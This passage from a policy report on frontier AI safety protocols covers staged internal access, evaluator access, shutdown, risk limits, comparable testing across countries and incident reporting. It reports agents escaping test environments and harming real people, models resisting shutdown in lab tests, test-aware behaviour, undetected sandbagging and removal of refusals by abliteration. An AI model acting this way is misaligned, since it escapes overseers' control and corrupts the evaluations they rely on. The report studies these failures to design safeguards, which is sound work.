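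Staff have to use a model to test it, so a protocol cannot require full testing before the first internal use, as it could before a release. A workable protocol would instead widen access in steps. A small team might begin with the model cut off from the internet and from the company's main code, and each new group of users or new permission would require a further test. This would slow the company's research, and developers that rely on AI to write their code would quickly feel the delay. They have more reason to resist this precaution than any other, and it is one of the hardest for an outsider to check.

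### Access for independent evaluators

The Seoul commitments asked companies to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate". The Code goes much further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator despite a genuine search. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a reluctant company could interpret either too broadly.

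In the Paris declaration, developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing practice is to admit no outside evaluators could argue that it already complies. Another passage commits all signatories to credible third-party evaluation against standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment is firmer, but it means little in a country without such standards.

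Even the best-established government tester can test only the models that developers choose to share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before deployment but has no legal power to make a company share a model. Developers have legitimate secrets, including details that would help an attacker. A protocol can protect these by letting evaluators work on the developer's premises and by having both sides agree in advance on what evaluators may publish. It should also specify what "access" means, because testing only the finished product, with its refusals in place, shows how well the safeguards work but may reveal little about the model's underlying abilities.

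### Shutdown, governance and staff who object

The Paris declaration is most specific about shutdown. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training and internal use. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent, only a pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds. Under the Code, a company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures concern whether the model is on the market, which is different from being able to stop a running system within minutes.

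The words "within their control" exclude a downloaded or stolen copy, and probably one that an agent has made on someone else's computer. The declaration does not specify who may order a shutdown or how quickly it must take effect. A protocol could name two people on duty at any hour, set a time limit of, say, ten minutes, and require an unannounced drill every quarter. Since some models in laboratory tests have disobeyed instructions in order to avoid being shut down, the shutdown mechanism should not depend on the model's cooperation.

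Shutting a model down completely also harms people if hospitals or power companies rely on it. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommend keeping several options open: human takeover, reduced functionality, a return to an earlier version, and shutdown. They also assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment and restricting what AI systems may do.

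All these procedures need people to run them. The Paris developers are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight, which doesn't require them to finish one. The Code is more specific about duties. A committee of the company's supervisory board oversees risk, particular managers are responsible for each risk, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the system works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing that person's team. In-house auditors expose fewer secrets to outsiders, but outside auditors are more credible. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take time from the people doing safety work.

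Staff are often the only people who know that a company has skipped a test. The Seoul text does not protect them. Under the Code, signs of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. In Paris, governments promised secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks, and developers recognised the need for reporting lines that protect internal researchers. Whether an employee can safely speak depends on which outside office takes the report, whether a confidentiality agreement still applies, and how soon someone must answer. A protocol could specify those details, but only national law can protect the employee from being sued or dismissed.

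### Where the texts agree

The table compares how limits work in four texts. It leaves out the AISI paper because AISI does not present it as a set of requirements.

| Text | Who sets the limits | How developers measure against them | What follows if a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, with outside input | By methods the company chooses | The company does not develop or deploy the model if it cannot reduce the risk enough. |
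| EU Code, 2025 | Each company, within rules about form | By state-of-the-art tests, including independent ones | The company does not proceed until it can show that the risk is acceptable. |
| Chinese framework, 2025 | The drafters propose common lines | By tests that include named benchmarks | A yellow line brings extra protection and oversight. A red line can stop further development or release. |
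| Paris declaration, 2026 | Nobody | By a common framework that the signatories have yet to write | The text has no rule for this. |

The three texts from 2024 and 2025 each set out a limit, then a test, then a consequence. The Paris declaration is the newest and has the highest-ranking signatories, but it lacks the limit and the consequence.

### Turning "assess cyber risk" into a protocol

If a protocol only required developers to "assess cyber risk", a developer could comply by giving its model a short test the day after release. METR (2025) has published a template safety framework, based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and blanks for a company to fill in. An advisory body would have to fill in some of those blanks itself. The following example shows how, with illustrative numbers.

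1. The procedure starts at whichever comes first: the model has used four times the training compute of the last model tested, employees outside the training team are about to get access, or release is 40 working days away.
2. An independent evaluator sets the model loose on 20 simulated company networks that the developer has never seen. The model gets ordinary hacking tools and ten attempts at each network, because a single attempt would usually miss an ability that works one time in ten. The developer supplies a version without refusal training. The networks have no connection to the internet, and a person who can stop the test watches it live.
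3. The evaluator files the complete logs of every attempt and notes any sign that the model recognised the test. The developer files its own results and the outcome of 100 hours of attacks on its safeguards.
4. The score is the number of networks that the model takes over completely at least once. With a score of 0 to 2, the developer may release the model normally. With 3 to 9, it may offer the model only to vetted security teams and must monitor their use. With 10 or more, it may not release the model, and only named employees may use it. If evidence is missing, or the model appears to have recognised the test, the next stricter rule applies.
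5. The chief risk officer, whose name is in the file from the start, signs the decision and the reasons within five working days. The head of product cannot hold this post. The chief executive can overrule the decision only to make it stricter.

Suppose a model takes control of eight networks in a test. The developer would normally release it to vetted security teams. But the evaluator finds two runs in which the model wrote that the network looked artificial, so the developer cannot release it. The developer can pay for a more realistic test and try again, but it cannot negotiate a more lenient result.

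The live monitoring in step 2 responds to a real accident. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, during one of its cyber evaluations, agents with internet access had gone outside their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had been given internet access to match the tools available to a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of the work. Isolation makes a test safer but less realistic, so the score may understate what the model could do outside the test environment.

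The rule about recognising tests has a worse flaw. It penalises a model only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, so a developer could pass by training its model not to mention it. An evaluator would need other evidence, such as whether the model behaves differently when the same task looks more realistic. Drafters should expect faults like this in any first version and test the protocol on existing models before recommending it.

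### Models that anyone can download

The example also shows why open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, object to rules that look neutral. A closed developer whose model scores eight can still sell it to vetted customers, but an open-weight developer with the same score cannot release its model openly, because it cannot choose who uses published weights. Of the five practices in the GovAI survey, monitoring and access control stop working once the weights are public. Refusal training remains, but users can remove it, for example through abliteration, which involves finding and suppressing the pattern of activity inside a model that produces refusals.

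The case for openness is still considerable. Researchers outside the large companies can examine an open model closely, and countries without a frontier developer can run one on their own computers without depending on a foreign supplier. In the Paris declaration, developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards" and the importance of preserving the benefits of open development, but they don't commit to any specific action on either. The signatories include Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which have strong interests in open weights and might not have signed a firmer statement.

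Much of the disagreement is about what an open release adds to existing dangers. If an equally capable model is already available for download, one more may make little difference. The Code's security rules follow this reasoning and exempt models less capable than one the public can already download. The argument is weakest for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, because nobody can undo that release and every later developer can cite it to justify their own.

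The gap between open and closed models is narrowing. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Restrictions on a closed model therefore give defenders perhaps half a year to repair their software, unless open-weight developers also hold back their models.

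A protocol could use that time by having the developer first offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, and publish the weights some months later if nothing alarming had happened. Before publication, the evaluator would retrain a copy to remove its refusals and test that copy, since some users will do the same. The Commons committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible release, but most of the developers concerned are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. It therefore matters that Z.AI, one of the leading open-weight companies, has helped to write a risk framework for such models. Qiao and colleagues also call for better-coordinated governance of open models, with responses that depend on the severity of the risk.

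### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

The cut-offs in the cyber example were arbitrary. A test can show that a model takes over eight networks, but whether eight is too many depends on how much harm people are willing to accept in exchange for the model's benefits.

CeSIA, the French safety group that objected to the Paris declaration's lack of enforcement, also complained that the text sets no shared limits on risk for all signatories, as Stanciuc reports. The signatories do not appear to have answered this criticism publicly. Their best reply would be that they agreed to build a common framework for evaluation and risk management, and that a limit is hard to state before there is a common way to measure risk. But 27 nations had already agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI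 risks*, and the Paris text contains none two and a half years later.

In September 2026, CeSIA joined The Future Society and AI Safety Connect in a *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect later endorsed the Paris declaration, which sets no limits, so the campaigners disagree about whether such a text is worth supporting.

Developers have a case for setting the limits themselves, because they know their models best and can revise a threshold in a week when a new ability appears. But they also have a clear conflict of interest, since they earn the profits while other people bear most of the harm. The Commons committee concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

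Honest companies also could not limit the industry's total risk by acting separately. Suppose each developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. If the industry releases 30 such models a year and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3% a year and 26% over ten years. To keep the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000, each model would have to meet a limit of about 1 in 30,000. No single company controls how many models the others release, so somebody has to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the companies.

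But nobody can measure such probabilities well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Aviation engineers can count flights and failures, but there is no similar record of what criminals do with a new kind of model. An official limit of 1 in 30,000 might only encourage companies to produce calculations that fall just below it. Capability thresholds are cruder, but evaluators can check whether a model has reached them.

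An advisory body doesn't have a company's conflict of interest, but it also lacks a government's authority to accept risks on behalf of the public. It could still propose two or three possible limits for each danger, expressed as test results, and publish its best estimate of the harm to expect under each, with its uncertainty. Governments would then choose among the limits, and their voters could see what they had chosen.

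## How can tests give comparable results in different countries?

A limit expressed as a test result works across borders only if laboratories in different countries get about the same result for the same model. In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, Singapore and Britain gave one model the same reading test and got scores of 82.7, 77.5 and 73.3 out of 100. With a pass mark of 75, the model would have passed in two countries and failed in the third. The scores differed because the institutes had given the model different instructions, not because any of them had made a mistake.

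### What the joint tests found

The three institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's first three joint exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to judge any model.

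The reading test came from the first exercise, a pilot on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the American team had the model reason step by step and refined its instructions to suit the test. The other two teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore's team added worked examples. On a test of school mathematics, Singapore first got 89.9% and the Americans 96.4%. The teams then compared code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software to extract the answer from its text. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%. A table of scores doesn't show whether a gap comes from a faulty setup or a reasonable difference in method, so people need the logs to find out.

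The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third extended the work to AI agents, and the Network published its results in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

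One part of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A pass meant safe behaviour, such as refusing to create a false identity or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. Each model ran only once in each language, so small differences in pass rates mean little.

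The AI and human graders also disagreed. Two other AI models judged each run, and human annotators judged it separately. One AI judge differed from the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin they were stricter. A country that relied on an automated judge could therefore pass behaviour that another country failed. The humans also found some cases hard to judge, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

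The Canadian team found that the smaller model leaked less sensitive information in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at using its tools in Farsi and so failed to carry out the harmful instructions. The team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. Scoring rules should therefore separate refusals from failed attempts, since only a refusal is evidence of a working safeguard.

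For the cyber part, teams from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results most, and to the teams' surprise, most settings made little difference. When the teams took away the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes.

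This is some comfort, but the models tested were weak at hacking and succeeded in only about a tenth of attempts on the harder set. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget. Their account is also inconsistent about which model did worse at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The analysis names "Model E", but the list of key findings names "Model F". Outsiders cannot rerun the test to settle this because the published account does not identify the models.

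### One model, two verdicts

Suppose two countries agree that a developer may release a model normally only if it succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts to take over a simulated company network. A laboratory in country A makes 60 independent attempts and sees no successes. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

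(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

The model passes, but only just. With 58 attempts, the bound would have been slightly above 5%.

A laboratory in country B gives the model better tools, including a program that maps a network automatically. The model succeeds in 6 of 60 attempts, or 10%, and the laboratory fails it. If the tools had no effect, all six successes in the two laboratories' 120 attempts would fall in B's half only about 1.4% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Both laboratories did their work properly, but each measured the model together with a set of tools, and the agreement did not specify which tools to use.

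The countries would also need to agree on who bears the burden of proof. B's 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with its result, runs from just under 4% to just over 20%. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 5%, the model fails in B. If the regulator has to show that the rate is above 5%, the model passes in both countries, because B's interval includes rates slightly below 5%.

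Two laboratories that follow the same protocol can still reach opposite verdicts by chance. A model with a true success rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 60 attempts without a success, and a single success raises the upper bound to 7.7%. The laboratories would therefore disagree on this model about 42% of the time. With 300 attempts, the protocol could allow up to eight successes, and the model would pass about 85% of the time, but the laboratories would still disagree in about a quarter of cases.

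### Why 60 attempts may be worth only six

These calculations assume that each attempt is independent of the others, but laboratories often repeat a few tasks many times. Suppose the 60 attempts are ten tries at each of six networks, and the model can break into a given network either every time or never. The nine repeats at each network then add no information, so Country A has in effect seen 0 successes in 6, and its upper bound is 39% instead of 4.9%.

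Most cases fall between these extremes. A common approximation for the number of independent attempts that a test is worth is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number at each task, and *r* runs from 0, if attempts at the same task are unrelated, to 1, if they always end the same way. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, 60 attempts are worth about 16, and the bound for zero successes is roughly 17%. A laboratory that sees no successes cannot estimate *r* from its own results, because every attempt ended the same way. The protocol has to take *r* from earlier tests, or require 60 different tasks.

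The joint cyber tests had both kinds of task. About half of the puzzles in the easier set produced both successes and failures, so repeating them added information. But both models failed all ten attempts at one puzzle, and the agent whose log the team examined could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. The test environment was probably at fault. In another puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four failures out of ten. A fault like this can spoil many attempts and make a model look safer than it is. Varying the tasks does not help if they all run in the same faulty environment, so someone has to check that each task can be solved.

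### What the protocol has to fix

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way, but not that they always use identical prompts. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another and reveal little about what the second model can do.

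In tests of dangerous abilities, identical prompts make results comparable but may miss an ability, whereas tailored prompts find more but depend on the skill of whoever writes them. A protocol could require two runs, a standard one to compare laboratories and another after each laboratory has spent a fixed number of hours improving the setup. Only the second run would count towards the limit. The guide also advises evaluators to make such improvements on one set of tasks, typically 70–80% of them, and to report results only on the rest. Otherwise they may fit the setup to the particular questions in the test.

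The rules in this table are illustrations for the network test.

| What can differ | How it misleads | A rule that would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two hosting companies may run the same model with different abilities. | Both laboratories test the same version and check its digital fingerprint. |
| Prompts and tools | One laboratory finds an ability that the other misses. | Each starts with a standard toolkit and has 80 hours to improve it on practice tasks. |
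| Computing budget | The model runs out of tokens before it finishes. | Each attempt gets 5 million tokens, or more if practice runs show a benefit. |
| Attempts | Repeats of a few tasks look like a lot of evidence. | The test has 60 different tasks with five attempts at each, and the margin of error allows for repeats. |
| Scoring | A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. | The limit applies to the share of attempts. The report also gives the share of tasks solved at least once. |
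| Language | A model that cannot do the task looks safe. | Evaluators test in several languages and count refusals separately. |
| Burden of proof | The same interval supports both verdicts. | The model passes only if the 95% upper bound is below 5%. |

The guide is a good foundation for parts of such a protocol, but it covers only automated tests, mostly in question-and-answer form. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, which are the tests a frontier safety protocol needs most. Network members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

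### Models that recognise a test

Two laboratories could follow every rule in the table and still get a misleading result, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

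The models in this study had been asked to look for tests. Unprompted, they might not consider whether they were being tested, or might not act on their conclusion. The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark that put models in control of simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the episodes that look most like tests may also have the most obvious dangers. In one episode, a model suspected a test and noted that the correct response might be to refuse, but went ahead because it guessed that the testers wanted it to.

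Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence that this awareness affects its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced a model's awareness and decreased when they raised it. His organisation, Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment and gave its strong awareness of being tested as a reason.

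Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10% of the tasks it believes are real, never does so in tasks it recognises as tests, and recognises 60% of the test tasks. The laboratory will measure a rate of 4% (0.4 × 10%), and the model will pass under a 5% limit. Running 6,000 attempts instead of 60 would make the measurement more precise but no closer to the real rate of 10%. To keep the real rate below 5%, the laboratory would have to lower the pass mark to 2%. If the model recognised 90% of the tasks, the mark would have to be 0.5%, and if it recognised all of them, it could pass at any mark.

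A laboratory cannot make this correction reliably, because it does not know how many tasks the model recognised. The problem is worse for tests of ability, because a model may fail them on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it. A high score is still good evidence of ability, but a low score should be treated as provisional, and the developer should have to widen access in stages and watch how the model behaves in real use.

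Models' awareness that they are being tested also makes results harder to compare between countries. If one laboratory's tasks look more artificial than another's, that laboratory may pass more models even though both use the same limit. Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores beside test results. A protocol would have to define the score, since recognizing a test when asked is different from mentioning it unprompted or behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

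### A shared repository and mutual recognition

The repository promised by the Paris signatories could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results, according to the text published by the Dutch government. To make the results comparable, each entry would need to state the exact version of the model, the settings, the method, the margin of error and any conflict of interest. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives a similar list and shows why the margin of error matters. A score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better.

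The Network's members had not agreed on a form for such entries by February 2026. They thought report templates were useful but had not settled how flexible these should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Entries would also need a history of corrections, because published scores can change. OpenAI published its Astra system card on 3 September 2026 and changed the model's scores on a health test on 22 September, after finding that it had configured the test wrongly. A repository that had copied the first scores without updating them would now list the wrong ones.

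Mutual recognition means that one country agrees to accept tests carried out or certificates issued in another. It would spare developers from repeating similar tests in every market and help countries without their own laboratory. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in institutions and organisation. The Network's guide and joint exercises do not oblige any member to accept another member's results.

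Countries would find it easier to accept each other's test results than each other's decisions about whether to allow a model, because each could still apply its own limit on acceptable risk. For example, two countries could both accept B's finding of 6 successes in 60 attempts, for which the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 19%. A country with a 5% limit would block the model, and one with a 20% limit would allow it.

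Countries would still need reasons to trust each other's laboratories. Every year, the laboratories could all test the same model without seeing each other's scores, and any laboratory whose result fell outside an agreed margin could lose its recognition. The laboratories would also have to be independent of developers. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators not be owned by frontier companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ.

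Openness about conflicting results is especially useful here, because a conflict may be the first sign that two tests are not equivalent. The agreement should also settle which result applies when laboratories disagree. If one pass were enough, developers would take their models to the most lenient laboratory. The stricter result could apply until the laboratories had compared their logs and found the cause.

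A small group of like-minded countries could probably agree on all this fastest. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about standards for testing and measurement, but rated such a group's legitimacy as low because so many countries would be absent.

### Dangerous and confidential test content

Laboratories cannot publish everything that another country would need to repeat a test. A set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and a record of successful attacks on a model's safeguards shows attackers how to repeat them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests sharing different amounts with different audiences. The public would get a general account of the method and results. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under controls, and the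 developer would get the details it needs to repair its model. If a set of questions is too dangerous to publish, the laboratory can describe how it wrote and checked the questions and offer harmless examples.

Harmless questions need protection too, because once a test is public, developers may train later models on it, deliberately or not. A high score is then weak evidence of how a model will handle new problems. The Canadian guidance therefore recommends holding back a large proportion of the questions. This makes it harder to give developers detailed findings, because a developer that sees the exact tasks can train its model to pass them. A laboratory could describe the weakness straight away and release the tasks only after it has replaced them.

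Secrecy also makes it easier to change a test after seeing the result. To prevent this, the laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks and scoring rules before testing starts. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the content, but an inspector with the right clearance could later use it to confirm that nobody had altered the files.

If tests are kept secret, mutual recognition would require a country to rely on a test it cannot read. Two laboratories with different secret tests could check that the tests are equivalent by running both on the same ten older models and comparing the scores. This would expose large differences in difficulty, but it would less reliably expose differences in how easily models recognise that they are being tested. Older models are worse at recognising tests, so the two tests could give matching scores for all ten and still give different results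 for the newest model, if it recognised only one of them as a test.

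## Which incidents should be reported, to whom and how quickly?

Accidents can reveal dangers that tests miss, but only if the people who see them report them. On 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended, OpenAI published a technical report on it. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Some came weeks before the break-in. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its agents had left test environments and reached other systems.

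A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that caused, or came close to causing, grave harm or loss of control. A reporting protocol has to define which events count, rank them by severity, and set a deadline and when it starts to run. It must also settle who receives the report, who else may read it, what the developer has to do next, and what the public learns. These choices affect one another. A very broad definition with a two-day deadline would overwhelm the receiving office with trivial reports, and a rule that every report becomes public would make developers slower to file.

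### Deadlines in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The Code of Practice adds deadlines that depend on the type of harm, listed in Commitment 9 of the full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a general deadline for reporting incidents and a shorter one for emergencies. New York's RAISE Act has the same structure but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York deadlines in the table come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to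 amend the general business law* (2026).

| Text | First report due | When the clock starts | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved. | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
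| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the imminent risk. | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. The 24 hours run from discovery of the risk. | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |

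New York's 72 hours looks much stricter than most of the European deadlines, but it applies to far fewer events. Both states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
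- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would therefore have no duty to report it in either state until somebody was hurt. Under the EU Code, the theft itself is a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days. Both state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, however capable a smaller model may be.

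Whether the Hugging Face break-in must be reported depends on the definition. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, so it would count in California or New York only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth situation describes. It appears to fall under the Code's five-day deadline. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it has no legal duty to report what an unreleased model does in a test. The Code's own principles cover a model's whole life, including development before release. An international protocol should state plainly that it covers incidents during testing and internal use.

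The Code also requires the most follow-up. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the resolution. The state laws let a developer amend its first report but do not require a second one.

All three texts keep the reports confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, and the New York office will do so from 2028. A yearly summary is useful for studying trends, but it would come too late to warn other developers that use the same flawed test environment.

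The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It provides 29 criteria for describing an event, so that records from different countries can go into one database, but it doesn't set a reporting deadline or specify who should receive reports. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, the European Commission (2025) wrote that the EU seeks to align its incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible". The Commission has since published a separate template for general-purpose models, as MLex (2025) reported. An advisory body could start from the OECD framework and the Commission's template, and would mainly need to add deadlines and recipients.

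The Élysée's version of the Paris declaration treats incident reporting as urgent, but a political declaration cannot impose a deadline. If the signatories build an early-warning system, they will still have to decide which events trigger a warning and who must respond.

### Why developers keep near misses quiet

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. Under the Code, developers report near misses only as background to a serious incident that has already happened, for example as a pattern that preceded it. Neither state law requires reports of near misses, apart from some cases of deception. So OpenAI might not have had to report the early signs under any of the three texts.

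Near misses are useful to report partly because they are more common than serious accidents. Suppose AI models escape from test environments 60 times a year across the industry, two of those escapes cause serious harm, and developers then introduce a new safeguard. A year without serious harm would be weak evidence that the safeguard works, because an industry that averages two serious accidents a year would have none in about 14% of years by chance. A fall from 60 escapes to 30 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. However, it could mean that developers were reporting fewer of their escapes, so someone would have to check a sample of their logs.

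Besides embarrassing a developer, a report can attract a regulator or give evidence to someone who wants to sue. Let *c* be the cost to a company of reporting a near miss, *q* the chance that outsiders discover it anyway, and *F* the extra loss if they find out that the company hid it. Reporting costs *c*. Silence costs *q*(*c* + *F*) on average. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

*F* ≥ *c*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

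A near miss has no victim to complain, so *q*, the chance of discovery, is small. If reporting costs $2 million and *q* is 5%, then *F*, the additional loss a company faces if it is caught not reporting, has to be at least $38 million. California's maximum fine for failing to report a critical safety incident is $1 million, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Damage to the company's reputation would have to make up the difference. But if confidentiality and protection from penalties cut the cost of reporting to $50,000, *F* only has to be $950,000. Lowering the cost of reporting is therefore probably more realistic than threatening enormous fines.

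Aviation took this approach after a crash that wider sharing of an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The American aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting system. NASA, the space agency, has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

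An advisory body is well suited to be a recipient that cannot punish those who report. Other parts of NASA's aviation reporting system would be harder to copy. NASA receives reports from a very large number of pilots, so removing a pilot's name hides who sent the report. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that "an agent escaped during a hacking test" might identify the company to anyone in the field. The aviation system also protects individuals who made a mistake, but giving an AI company the same protection could shield a management decision to skip a safeguard. A protocol could limit the protection to near misses that a company reports promptly and then fixes.

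If OpenAI had recognised its early warnings and shared them under such a system, other developers could have checked their own test environments before the accidents later that summer, though it is uncertain whether they would have. A reporting duty does not help when staff overlook the event, so the protocol would also need to require developers to search their logs for escapes after every high-risk test.

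### Rating an event before anyone is hurt

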